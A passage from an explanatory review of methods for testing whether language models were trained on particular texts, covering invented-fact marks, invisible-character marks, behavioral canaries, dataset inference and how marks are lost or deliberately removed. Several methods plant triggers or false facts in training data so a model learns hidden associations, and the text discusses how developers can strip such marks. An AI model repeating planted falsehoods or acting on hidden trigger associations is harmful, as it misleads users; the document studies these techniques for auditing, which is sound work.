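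The conditions in these experiments were favourable, though. The documents made up at least half a percent of the extra training text, the models saw that text just before the fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning was mild, a single pass over some trivia questions. A commercial assistant might say it has never heard of Heritage Pie even if it retains a little information from the documents. Asking it to choose from the list of 50 countries might reveal such weak knowledge, but Cui and colleagues scored only free-text answers.

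### Invisible characters

An owner can also mark existing texts for a chat-only test without changing any visible words. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, by Yanming Li, Cédric Eichler and others, many of them at the French research institute Inria, describes a way to do this for fine-tuned models. A company that fine-tunes a model to write poetry or screen job applicants may use only a few thousand texts, so a few dozen marked ones can be a noticeable share.

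Unicode, the standard catalogue of computer characters, includes many that are invisible on screen, and the team uses 121 of them. Each mark is a sequence of 32 of these characters. The first 20 form a "cue" and the last 12 a "reply". The owner scatters most of the cue through one passage, and the rest, followed by the reply, through the next. A model trained on enough such texts learns to follow the cue with the reply. To test a model, the owner sends it the first passage and enough of the opening of the second to complete the cue, then searches the model's continuation for the reply.

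The team controls false positives with the same kind of rank test used for canaries. A trusted third party gives the owner a set of marks, and the owner publishes one at random and keeps the others as decoys. Each mark's score is the number of prompts that produce its reply. One weakness is that anyone who copies and pastes the text may copy the invisible mark too.

In the February 2026 version, the Inria team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on blog posts, poems and news articles, usually 1,000 texts at a time. The reply almost never appeared when only a few texts were marked. For blog posts, the reply rate rose steeply at about 40 marked texts for Llama and 60 for Mistral, then levelled off at around 75% of prompts.

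In the final test, 29 of 30 published marks outranked all 99 decoys. None of the more than 100,000 prompts produced a decoy's reply. With 100 candidates, the rank test guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 1%, but this result suggests the real rate is much lower. Marks from 50 owners in one collection didn't weaken each other, while lookalike letters failed in the same setting.

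These experiments used adapters, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The researchers don't claim that the method works for pre-training or reinforcement learning. A developer can also easily strip out invisible characters, and a chat interface may do so as well. When the team asked three public chatbots to repeat 130 invisible characters, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat returned all of them, but ChatGPT returned only 32. An alphabet of 32 characters still allows about 10¹⁸ different replies, but the owner has to choose the alphabet before publishing, without knowing which characters future chatbots will let through.

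### Business customers' private documents

Companies that give a chatbot confidential documents rely on the provider's promise about what happens to those documents. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, cite statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that by default they don't train their main models on such data, particularly when it comes from business and API customers. The three Google researchers wanted to know whether an outsider could check this.

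One study focused on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. Ordinary canaries fail here because the model isn't learning to predict the document's text. With random strings in the documents, the test had an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing.

An auditor can try to teach the model to associate a made-up label with a nonsense signature. The auditor opens an account and uploads documents that contain the label, "Protocol Marker" followed by random characters. Each question about a document comes with an instruction to add the signature, such as ZXYPRKLMQST, near the start of the answer if the document contains the label. The auditor then tends to rate answers with the signature higher. If the provider trains on these ratings together with the documents, the model may learn the association. Later, the auditor shows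 the model new documents with and without the label, leaves out the instruction, and measures how much more probable the label makes the signature.

For each of two tasks, Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models to simulate different providers. Half of the simulated providers trained on the documents, and half used only the questions, answers and ratings. When the auditor's conversations made up 1% of the training data, the test caught 67% of the violators on question answering and 60% on meeting summaries, at a false positive rate of 10%. These figures are rough, and the 90% confidence interval for the 67% figure runs from 33% to 77%. When the auditor's share fell to 0.1%, the signal disappeared.

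The reward model, which learns to predict the ratings, strongly preferred the signature after the label, but training passed only 17–23% of that preference on to the final model.

An auditor might be able to supply 1% of the feedback data if the dataset is small. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used about 31,000 examples, so 1% would be roughly 310 rated conversations. A current provider may have far more feedback and may filter out odd-looking conversations. The researchers say both possibilities are untested.

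A false positive rate of 10% is too high to justify an accusation. If one provider in 20 broke its promise, only about a quarter of positive results would be correct. The team also set the threshold using 50 models it knew to be clean, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. The auditor could avoid needing them by ranking the real label's effect among the effects of random, unused labels, but the team didn't try this.

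The test also needs log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggest that an auditor without them could count how often the signature appears in repeated answers, at greater cost and with less statistical power. The cost would probably be prohibitive. In the question-answering experiment, the label made the signature only about 8% more probable. Suppose the model wrote the signature in one answer out of 1,000, which is a high rate for a nonsense string. The auditor would need nearly two million answers with the label, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

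Even a reliable version of the test would check only part of the promise. The simulated providers that counted as compliant still trained on customers' questions and the model's answers, so a provider could pass by leaving out the documents while still training on the rest of the conversation. The auditor would also have to check the provider's terms, because a provider might treat a submitted rating as permission to use the conversation.

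### Memory or web search?

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. If the pages about Heritage Pie are still online, a chatbot could find them and answer "Argentina" even if its developer never trained on them.

The best protection is an interface that gives the model no access to search. OpenAI's Chat Completions, an interface for programmers, doesn't support tools such as web search for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so a correct answer there should come from the model's training. Telling a chatbot not to search is weaker, because the tester can't be sure it complied.

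A tester with only the chat window can plant a second invented fact after the model's knowledge cutoff, with details chosen at random and independently of the first. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If the chatbot gets the later fact right as well, it is probably searching the web, or the stated cutoff is wrong.

The tester can also edit the live pages before the test so that the pie comes from Norway. A model that learned from the old pages should still say Argentina, while one that reads the new pages should say Norway. However, search engines and archives may keep old copies for some time. The site's server logs can show whether a chatbot fetched a page during the test, but not whether it read a copy stored elsewhere. The tester should also ask each question in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory turned off, so that an earlier chat can't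 supply the answer.

### The harm of planted falsehoods

An invented fact is useful as a mark only if the model repeats it, which means the model gives false information. OLMo, for example, "correctly" answered 76.5% of the questions about Heritage Pie, a dish that doesn't exist.

Cui and colleagues propose hiding the documents from ordinary visitors to the website. They argue that any loss of data quality then affects only unauthorized scrapers. But people who later use the model also get the false answers, though they have done nothing wrong. A developer with a licence or another lawful basis for using the page may also collect the hidden text. A chatbot that searches the web for a user may collect it too, and the falsehood then reaches a human reader without any model being trained on it. The Inria team objects that planting incorrect facts in a text may be unacceptable in itself.

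The harm depends on the subject, since a fake medical device might hurt someone but a fake pie is unlikely to. Cui and colleagues say they excluded high-stakes fields such as law and medicine, although the earlier version's categories included law, medical instruments and weapons. Even harmless inventions could damage a newspaper's reputation if readers found them in its pages.

A publisher could avoid the deception by presenting the invented details as fiction, for example in a short story about a village and its pie. The tester could then ask what the villagers put in the pie, and a correct answer wouldn't mislead anyone. Cui and colleagues did not test this, and labeling the text as fiction could make it easier for a developer to filter out.

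## What can be shown about works that were never marked?

Invented facts, like every other mark, must be in a text before a developer collects it. The main option for an unmarked back catalogue that has been online for years is dataset inference, which pools weak evidence from many documents.

### How dataset inference works

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to large language models. They imagine an author who brings two sets of passages to a neutral arbiter with access to the model's loss. The suspect set contains published passages that the developer may have trained the model on. The held-out set contains comparable passages that the developer can't have seen, such as rejected drafts of the same chapters.

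The arbiter splits each set at random into two halves, A and B. For every passage in the A halves, it computes 52 membership scores, including the loss, Min-K% and the compression score. It then fits a linear regression to find the weighting of these scores that best separates the suspect passages from the held-out ones. The arbiter has to fit a new regression for each collection because no single score works on all of them. For example, a score that compares a passage with copies in which synonyms replace some words did well on philosophy papers but worse than guessing on medical abstracts.

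Next, the arbiter applies the learned weights to the B halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect passages still score as more familiar. With 52 scores, the regression can find a weighting that separates almost any two samples by luck, but a lucky weighting shouldn't work on new passages. The arbiter repeats the procedure with ten random splits and combines the p-values using a strict formula, under which ten p-values of 0.01 combine to almost 0.1.

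Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models, which were trained on a dataset called the Pile. The Pile's creators had set aside some of its texts at random. For each of 20 parts of the Pile, the team compared 1,000 passages that the model had trained on with 1,000 from the texts set aside. With the largest model, every p-value was below 0.1, and many were below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 passages were enough for more than half of the parts.

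The team also ran 20 comparisons between unused passages and other unused passages, and none gave a p-value below 0.1. This is encouraging, but with so few comparisons, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no false alarms even if the true false positive rate were 10%.

### Drafts and blog posts

Authors don't reject drafts at random. Zhang and colleagues object that a published article is usually more polished and complete than its drafts, so a model may predict it better without having trained on it. They add, with Harry Potter as their example, that publication changes what other people write. The regression makes this problem worse because it uses any difference that separates the two sets, whether it comes from polish or from training.

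Such differences can be large. In *WildTrace* (2026), a membership score separated maths problems from question-answering texts with an AUC of 0.95, even though the model had trained on neither.

Even a random held-out set can produce false alarms. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They then used dataset inference to compare two groups of posts that the model had not trained on. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on one of the groups, with p-values of 0.002 or lower. They attribute these results to small differences in topic between the groups, which a text classifier could barely detect.

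But they had shuffled the posts, so those differences arose by chance, and a valid test should allow for them. The problem is probably that the team took between 5 and 25 passages from each post, and the t-test treats passages from the same post as independent evidence even though they share a subject and style. STAMP has a similar weakness. Rerunning the whole test on many random reshufflings of the posts would have given a valid p-value, but this wouldn't help an author whose drafts differ systematically from the published text.

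### Machine-written comparison texts

Zhao and colleagues suggest generating the held-out set instead. They fine-tune a language model on part of the author's work, give it the beginnings of short passages from the rest, and have it write new endings. The real endings form the suspect set and the generated ones form the held-out set.

Generated text still differs slightly from human writing, so the team trains two classifiers to tell the real endings from the generated ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does better, the scores contain information that the first couldn't get from the text, which suggests that the developer trained on the real endings.

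The inference isn't conclusive, because log-probabilities can help identify machine-written text even when the model has trained on neither version. The team reduces this risk by counting only differences in the direction training would produce. Training lowers the loss on the real endings, whereas machine-written text tends to have a lower loss to begin with.

On 16 parts of the Pile, the method gave p-values below 0.05 for every set the model had trained on and above 0.05 for every set it hadn't. But four of the unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false alarms at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

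The method also needs a lot of text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested it on collections the size of a typical benchmark, and it was right in only 12 of 32 cases, mostly because it failed to detect training. With so little text to learn from, the generator wrote endings that a classifier could easily recognize, which hid any effect of training. This problem largely disappeared when the generator learned from a much larger collection, so the method suits a newspaper archive better than a single book.

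*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) applies a related idea to image generators. The method uses altered copies of the suspect images as the held-out set and estimates what share of the collection the developer used.

### A model with a twin

In the OLMo 2 1B experiment introduced at the start, Banaei and colleagues used a coin flip to choose which document in each pair to insert, so they didn't have to look for a fair held-out set. Their experiment is the clearest evidence of how much a single unmarked document reveals and how much pooling helps.

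The team started from the Allen Institute's checkpoint and trained on the institute's data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the chunks with documents of their own, mainly research papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The institute's model therefore serves as a twin, trained almost identically but without the inserted documents.

The two documents in each of the 7,814 pairs came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths, and were about equally easy for the earlier checkpoint to predict. The team also searched the institute's training data for passages of 40 or more words shared with the documents meant to be new, and replaced the 156 documents that had matches. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of new documents, each inserted once.

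The main score, called the reference ratio, is a document's average log-probability per token under the new model minus the same figure under the twin. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document scored higher than its partner. But the average difference was 0.022 and its standard deviation was 0.031, so the scores of inserted and uninserted documents overlapped heavily. As a result, the test caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%.

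The reliability of a positive result also depends on how many of the tested documents the developer used. If the developer used half of them, 79% of positive results would be correct. If it used one in 20, only 17% would be, and if it used one in 500, fewer than 1% would be.

Averaging over pairs makes the difference much easier to detect. The expected difference for a single pair is about 0.71 standard deviations. Averaging 13 pairs divides the standard deviation by √13, or about 3.6, so the expected average is about 2.6 of these smaller standard deviations above zero. A test at the 5% level requires about 1.6, which the average exceeds roughly 80% of the time.

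### How close the reference model must be

No outsider has a twin, so the team also tried two references that an outsider might have. One was another of the institute's own runs, which used the same data in a different order. The other was the published checkpoint from just before the final stage:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Pairs needed for 80% power |
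|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same data, different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

A retrained model is nearly as good as the twin, but only because it learned from exactly the same mixture of data. Someone testing a commercial model would have to reconstruct that mixture and pay for the training. An earlier checkpoint is far cheaper, but it helps only with documents the developer added afterwards. If a document was already in the earlier data, both models learned from it and much of the difference between them disappears.

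The pair counts in the table are for a 5% false positive rate, which is too high for an accusation. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the same calculation gives roughly 50 pairs for the twin and more than 350 for the earlier checkpoint. A large publisher could supply that many documents, but it would also need a matched, unused partner for each one.

Short, formulaic documents were easier to detect individually. When the team set a separate threshold for each type of document, it detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 5.5% of full research papers. Adjusting each score for how much it varied from token to token raised the detection rate for research papers to 12.5%. Using more of a long paper didn't help much, since the first 4,096 tokens contained almost all the useful evidence.

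### More documents don't fix an unfair comparison

About 90% of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from research papers, and this made the model better at predicting research papers in general. Papers they did not insert gained 0.042 per token compared with the twin, more than the 0.023 that an inserted paper gained over its partner.

Comparing the works with a different kind of text would therefore give a false alarm. The team compared 13 research papers that neither model had trained on with unused Stack Exchange posts. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers. Adding more papers would make the wrong answer look more certain. A scientific publisher could get the same false alarm about a developer that had trained on other publishers' papers but on none of the publisher's own.

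### Copies, formats and later training

Repetition makes individual documents much easier to detect. The effect on the log-probability grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 6% of research papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies and one or two unusual papers determined each threshold. Even so, a work that appears on eight websites may be testable on its own, although the result wouldn't show which site the developer had copied.

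The format of the text matters too. For some papers, the team trained the model on text from the papers' source files and then measured the effect on the text of the PDF. The effect on the PDF text was about a third as large as the effect on the source text (95% interval: 10% to 53%). Publishers rarely know which version a developer collected or how the developer's software extracted the text.

Later training erased much of the trace. Documents inserted near the start of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect, compared with 82% for those inserted near the end. However, training adjusts the weights more strongly at the start, so the early documents had a larger effect to begin with. By the end, early and late documents were about equally detectable, so the loss isn't visible in the final model. This balance depends on how the developer reduces the size of the adjustments during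 training, so other models may not show it.

After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained, but the variation between documents grew and the AUC for single documents fell from 0.767 to 0.697. By the same calculation as before, a test at the 5% level would need about 21 pairs instead of 13. The documents that stood out afterwards were often different from the ones that stood out before.

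All these figures come from one model with 1 billion weights and the last 50 billion tokens of its training. The team didn't have the resources to rerun the first 4 trillion. The figures could be higher or lower for commercial models, which are larger but train on far more data. The researchers also placed each document at the start of a training chunk, which may have made it easier to detect. They chose the reference ratio in advance but added the analysis of collections later, so the figure of 13 pairs still needs confirmation in a new experiment.

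### A list of suspicious documents

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, by Shengjie Niu, Yeheng Ge and Jian Huang, presents a method for identifying individual documents a model was trained on, not just testing a whole collection, while limiting the share of documents wrongly identified.

The method splits each document into chunks and computes several membership scores for each chunk. It combines these scores using weights learned from documents that the auditor knows were or weren't in the training data. The document's overall score gives extra weight to chunks with strong evidence, because a model may have memorized only a few passages of a long work. The method then ranks this score among the scores of unused documents and computes a p-value with the same formula as the canary test.

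The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure determines which documents go on the list. Suppose a publisher tests 100 documents and accepts that, on average, up to 10% of those listed may be false accusations. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.001, the second smallest with 0.002, the third with 0.003, and so on, then lists every document up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.0025 and 0.009, and none of the larger ones meet their thresholds, the list contains three documents. Bonferroni's correction would compare every p-value with 0.001 and list only one document.

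The 10% limit is an average over many audits, so a particular list may exceed it. The publisher also needs many unused documents for comparison. To list just one document out of 100, that document's p-value must be 0.001 or less, which requires at least 999 unused documents.

Niu, Ge and Huang tested the method on three collections. The last column gives the share of used documents that the method listed with a 10% limit on false accusations, in the best case, when the developer had used all or most of the documents tested:

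| Documents | How the model trained on them | AUC | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Share listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Pre-training | 0.755 | 15.6% | 11–13% |
| AI-written web text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 0.848 | 15.2% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.970 | 53.5% | Over 90% |

The research papers show how much harder it is to name documents than to detect that a developer used the collection. When the model had trained on half of the papers, a test of the whole collection succeeded about 75% of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. The list included fewer than 10% of the papers that the model had trained on. (The collection test shuffles whole documents between the two groups, so it avoids counting passages from one document as independent.)

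Banaei and colleagues found an even larger gap when they applied the same procedure to OLMo with a limit of 5%. They ran it on all their new documents, half of which the model had trained on. Of the 4,832 inserted documents, the procedure listed none when it used the reference ratio and 54 when it used the score adjusted for variation between tokens.

The limit on false accusations depends on a fair comparison set, just as dataset inference does. When Niu, Ge and Huang used a comparison set of mostly long medical answers, the share of false accusations rose above 10% in collections where the model had trained on only a tenth of the records. The method also needs some documents whose status the auditor already knows. The researchers suggest getting them from the developer, who may have little reason to cooperate in a dispute.

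### Testing a collection through chat

All of these methods need log-probabilities, or at least the loss. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses only a model's answers and works for fine-tuning data made up of questions and answers.

To test whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, researchers take five open models that have not trained on it and fine-tune a version of each on it. They then select questions whose answers become much more similar to the dataset's answers after fine-tuning in all five models. For example, when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on one such dataset and asked it what a verb is, it gave the dataset's examples in the same order, from swimming to skydiving. They put the selected questions to the suspect model, and if most of its answers are closer to those of the fine-tuned models than to those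 of the original ones, they conclude that its developer used the dataset.

The team tested 40 models on each of four public datasets. Half of the models had trained on the dataset and half had not, and the test classified all 160 correctly. In a harder version, the models that had not trained on the target half of a dataset had trained on the other half. The test wrongly flagged five of 100 models. Adding more reference models corrected three of these errors but sometimes left fewer than 50 questions on which to base the result. The test relies on a majority vote and has no p-value, so its false positive rate can only be estimated from its errors in experiments.

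It became less reliable when a developer used only part of the dataset. When models were trained on three-quarters of the examples, it missed one of ten models on two of the four datasets. When they were trained on half, it missed some models on all four datasets, and three of ten on two of them. Zhou and colleagues argue that dataset inference is no longer suitable when a developer used less than half of a dataset. Rights holders might disagree, since a developer that took 40% of a newspaper's archive would have used much of its work.

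In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead have the suspect model generate many texts, then measure how closely these match the owner's collection in wording and meaning. They report that this worked for medical and legal data even when the developer had paraphrased the data or had trained the final model on another model's answers to hide the source.

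Neither method is much use to a newspaper that suspects a developer of pre-training on its articles. Articles aren't written as questions and answers, and they make up a far smaller share of a pre-training corpus than they would of a fine-tuning dataset.

### Which back catalogues can be tested

Large publishers have enough documents for dataset inference, but a fair held-out set is harder to find, because its documents must have stayed out of the developer's hands more or less by chance. An exam board might have one if it writes thousands of questions, picks some at random for each published paper, and keeps the rest secret. It would have to exclude any published questions that students had discussed online. A newspaper's rejected articles would be a poor comparison, because an editor had a reason to reject each one.

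The exam board would also need a suitable model to test. Suppose it suspects that a developer added the board's questions in the last stage of training an open-weight model, and the developer has released the checkpoint from before that stage. If the effect is as large as in OLMo, a few hundred published questions and as many secret ones could provide strong evidence. With a closed chatbot, the board would have no checkpoint and often no log-probabilities. The chat-only tests would help only if the developer had fine-tuned the model on most of the questions.

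## How do marks get lost, and what does a negative result mean?

An owner who marks a text in advance doesn't need a held-out set, but the mark has to reach the model along with the text. A negative result is correct if data cleaning removes the whole page, because the developer didn't train on it, but wrong if cleaning removes only the mark and keeps the article. Most of the experiments described so far put marks straight into the training data, so their detection rates don't account for marks lost in cleaning.

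### From web page to plain text

A developer may get an article from a source that never carried the mark, such as a syndicated copy, a licensed feed, or a crawl made before the owner planted it. If the developer does collect the marked page, a program called an extractor converts its HTML into plain text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden elements, along with navigation bars, as clutter that makes this step necessary. The extractor may therefore remove a random string hidden in the page's code, even though the crawler collected it. Wei and colleagues, who suggested hiding strings this way, assumed that they would survive preprocessing.

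Extractors also differ in which pages they preserve. Li and colleagues ran the same web crawl through three popular extractors and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. A site's pages may therefore reach one developer's model and not another's because the developers chose different extractors, a choice the site's owner can't see.

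One of the three, jusText, classifies each block of text partly by its length and its share of very common words, such as "the". It generally removes tables, and according to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) it also drops whole pages that lack recognizable signs of language. Such a program would probably classify a random string standing alone as clutter. The string would be more likely to survive inside an ordinary paragraph, but readers would see it there.

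Invisible characters avoid this problem because they sit inside the visible text. The Inria team, in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, posted 130 of them on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub and recovered all 130 from each site's source code. But at most 20 survived in PDFs, and only two did with the common font Helvetica.

### Quality filters and deduplication

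Developers discard most of the text they extract. The quality filter in the pipeline that Li and colleagues used keeps only the highest-scoring 11% of pages. The Inria team rebuilt the cleaning steps of six public datasets and tested them on text marked with invisible characters. Five removed none of the 130 characters and the sixth removed seven, but some gave the marked text a lower quality score. The team points out that if a filter then rejects the text, this suits an owner who never wanted it used.

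Other pipelines filter text more strictly. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui and colleagues removed all non-English characters from their data as basic preprocessing before testing their own marks. That step would probably delete invisible characters and lookalike letters but keep the rest of the article.

They then tested how three kinds of mark fare against deduplication, using 10 million tokens of ordinary text. One filter removed exact repeats of 50 words or more, and another removed documents that were more than 80% similar. A third, discussed below, was designed to find marks:

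| Mark | Exact repeats | Similar documents | Filter aimed at marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of 10 characters, 10 copies | Survived | Survived | Found |
| Identical 100-token passage, 25 copies | About half removed | Survived | Found |
| Invented fact, 25 differently worded documents | Survived | Survived | Not found |

The random strings survived the first filter because they were short. The 80-character strings that Wei and colleagues used in their larger experiments are easier to detect in a model, but may be long enough for such a filter to catch. Some developers also remove repeated paragraphs of any length, which would catch a string that forms its own paragraph on every page. The second filter compares whole documents, so a short mark inside a long article hardly changes the comparison.

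Making a trap easier for a model to memorize can also make it more likely to be filtered out. The strangest traps in the CroissantLLM experiment were the easiest to detect, but quality filters target strange text. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) argue in *Mosaic Memory* that traps resembling human writing should pass, since a filter strict enough to remove them would also remove useful text. They left testing this to later work.

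### Traps that vary from copy to copy

An owner can also evade deduplication by changing each copy slightly, provided the model still connects the copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much this reduces memorization. They wrote canaries of 100 tokens and tossed a coin for each one to decide whether to add it and a set of altered copies to the data for further training of an existing model. They then worked out how many exact copies would have made the canaries equally detectable.

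The results show how much each altered copy contributed, as a fraction of what an exact copy contributes. The first two rows cover four models with between 1 and 3 billion weights, and the others cover only GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Change to each copy | Fraction of an exact copy's effect |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| A random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
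| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore have a larger effect than one exact copy. The model seems to learn mainly from the tokens the copies share, not from their common meaning. Paraphrases by GPT-4o shared about 73% of the original's tokens and had an effect of 0.34, while those by a small Llama model shared about 37% and had an effect of 0.13.

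Ordinary deduplication looks for long exact repeats, which a few changes can break up. In a 2024 experiment, Shilov and colleagues gave each of 100 books ten copies of a 100-token trap and fine-tuned CroissantLLM on the books. The AUC was 0.90 with exact copies, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Replacing four tokens in each copy at random positions lowered the AUC to 0.87, but the longest stretch shared by any two copies still averaged 61 tokens, so a filter for repeats of 50 tokens would usually have caught them. When the researchers spread the four changes evenly, the longest shared stretch fell to 41 tokens and the AUC was still 0.86.

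Near-copies also survive in real training data, such as SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens from which its creators had removed near-identical documents. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times in the dataset and found an average of roughly 4,000 further versions of each passage that differed by at most 14 edits. Many come from templated text, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ in little besides the commune's name. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each passage.

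Varying the copies doesn't weaken the statistical guarantee, because the owner can still draw the original trap at random, derive the altered copies from it, and later rank the original against other traps from the same draw.

### Machine rewriting and later training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner or more varied text and train on the result. The paraphrase figures above are the closest evidence on how this affects a trap, but they probably overstate how well it survives, because the original canary was also in the training data. A rewriting model is unlikely to preserve a random string or invisible characters, and it would replace a secret preference for green tokens with its own choice of words.

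Invented facts are more likely to survive rewriting, since a good rewrite keeps the facts. In the Heritage Pie experiments, models learned the ingredients from documents that all worded them differently. But Cui and colleagues didn't test a developer's rewriting process, which might shorten the documents or leave the pie out.

A mark that reaches the training data can still be too rare to learn, or it can fade later. But *Perturb Your Data* (2025), which marks a text by paraphrasing it, reports detecting marked collections that each made up less than 0.001% (fewer than 50,000 tokens) of the 5 billion tokens used for further training.

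Further training on other text can weaken a mark. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) took a model fine-tuned on watermarked instructions and trained it on 2.94 million unmarked examples. The p-value rose from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶, so the trace was weaker but still unmistakable. A mark that was barely detectable to begin with could become undetectable. *LexiMark* (2025), which replaces words with synonyms, reports that further training lowered the AUC from 0.970 to 0.867 in a small Pythia model. The AUC for unmarked books was already 0.873 before further training, so the mark had supplied only part of the original signal.

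Post-training removed little of the average effect of ordinary documents in the OLMo 2 experiment, but it may remove more of the effect of random strings. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models forget random strings faster than facts in natural language.

### Deliberate removal

Wei and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues, and the Inria team concede that a developer who knows about a marking method can remove the marks. The Inria team adds that removing them can make the test miss real training use but doesn't produce false accusations, because the random draw still limits those.

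The third filter in the deduplication table looked for text that was statistically unusual compared with the rest of the data. Random strings and identical passages stood out, but the documents about Heritage Pie blended in. Cui and colleagues concluded that removing them this way would also discard a lot of ordinary text. However, a developer who knew the name of the invented thing could search for it and remove the documents.

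Paraphrasing is a more thorough defence. In the Inria team's tests, invisible characters survived a range of simple alterations, but not substantial rewriting by another model. Weinberg reports that SIGIL's canaries remain detectable, with an AUC of 0.864, even after a developer paraphrases everything. But that figure comes from simulated scores, not a trained model, and depends on the assumption that 31% of the canary signal survives, so it can't show whether a real model would learn a canary from paraphrased text.

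Some measures taken for other reasons can also hide marks. Differentially private training adds noise to limit how much any one training example can affect the model. Wei and colleagues warn that it may stop a model from memorizing marks, but add that it might also help make the use of the data fair. The usual guarantee covers one example at a time, so it weakens when thousands of pages carry the same string.

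Watermarks in a model's output can interfere too, because they change the probabilities that a tester measures. Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation*, added strong watermarks to five models and found that the AUCs of membership tests fell by up to 16 percentage points. The effect varied a lot. On Llama-30B, the AUC of a test that compares a text with a lower-case copy fell from 87.9% to 80.9%, while that of Min-K% hardly changed. The drops may not carry over exactly to canaries, because some of the data came from WikiMIA, where differences in date inflate the scores. A tester who knows the watermarking scheme can correct for some of the effect.

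### Whose costs are higher?

Varied traps take the owner little work. A language model can produce the altered copies automatically, and because each has 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy's effect, the owner needs about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many, if that ratio holds for larger numbers of copies. The owner still has to find a place for the traps, since readers would object to seeing them in every article and an extractor may remove them from the hidden parts of a page.

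Finding every near-copy takes a developer much more computing time than finding exact repeats. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama for near-copies of only 100 passages, and they scanned just 5% of the dataset to save computing time. A developer could instead delete exact repeats of 20 tokens, but this would also remove parts of many legitimate documents that share standard wording.

Deliberate removal also carries a legal risk. If a court orders a developer to hand over its data-processing code, a filter that deletes canaries but keeps the articles around them suggests that the developer knew about the marks and wanted the articles anyway, while a general filter for clutter has an innocent explanation. US law also prohibits knowingly removing copyright information to conceal infringement, although a secret random string may not qualify.

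None of this protects the weakest marks, which are hidden code and unusual characters. A developer can easily strip them and justify it as routine cleaning, so an owner shouldn't rely on these marks alone. Dropping every page from a site known to use canaries is also easy and carries little legal risk, but the developer then loses the articles, and the owner may want them excluded anyway.

### Why silence confirms little

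Suppose that, before any test, a developer seems equally likely to have used a site's articles or not. The test has 80% power and a 1% false positive rate. In 1,000 such cases, 500 developers used the articles, and the test misses 100 of them. The other 500 didn't, and 495 of them test negative. Of the 595 negative results, 100 are wrong, so a developer who tests negative still has about a 17% chance of having used the articles.

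The 80% power figure has to account for every way the mark can be lost. If it covers only cases in which the mark reached the training data, and cleaning removes the mark half the time, the real power is about 40%. The chance that a developer with a negative result used the articles is then about 38%.

Even 80% is optimistic for many current methods. The 50-token traps that Meeus and colleagues planted were practically undetectable at 100 copies each, although all of them were in CroissantLLM's training data. Chance also affects the result, even under good conditions. The Inria team planted five marks, one at a time, in the news articles used to fine-tune Mistral-7B. On average, about 52 prompts per mark produced the secret reply. The best mark had about 111 such prompts, and one mark had none, although the model had trained on it too.

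Adding more canaries helps only if one can be lost without the others. A cleaning step that removes one of ten strings from the same hidden part of a page will probably remove them all. An owner could combine a string in the page code with a varied trap in visible text and a story containing invented details. If all three tests are negative, a single cleaning step is unlikely to be the reason. The owner would have to correct for running three tests, which makes each one slightly less sensitive.

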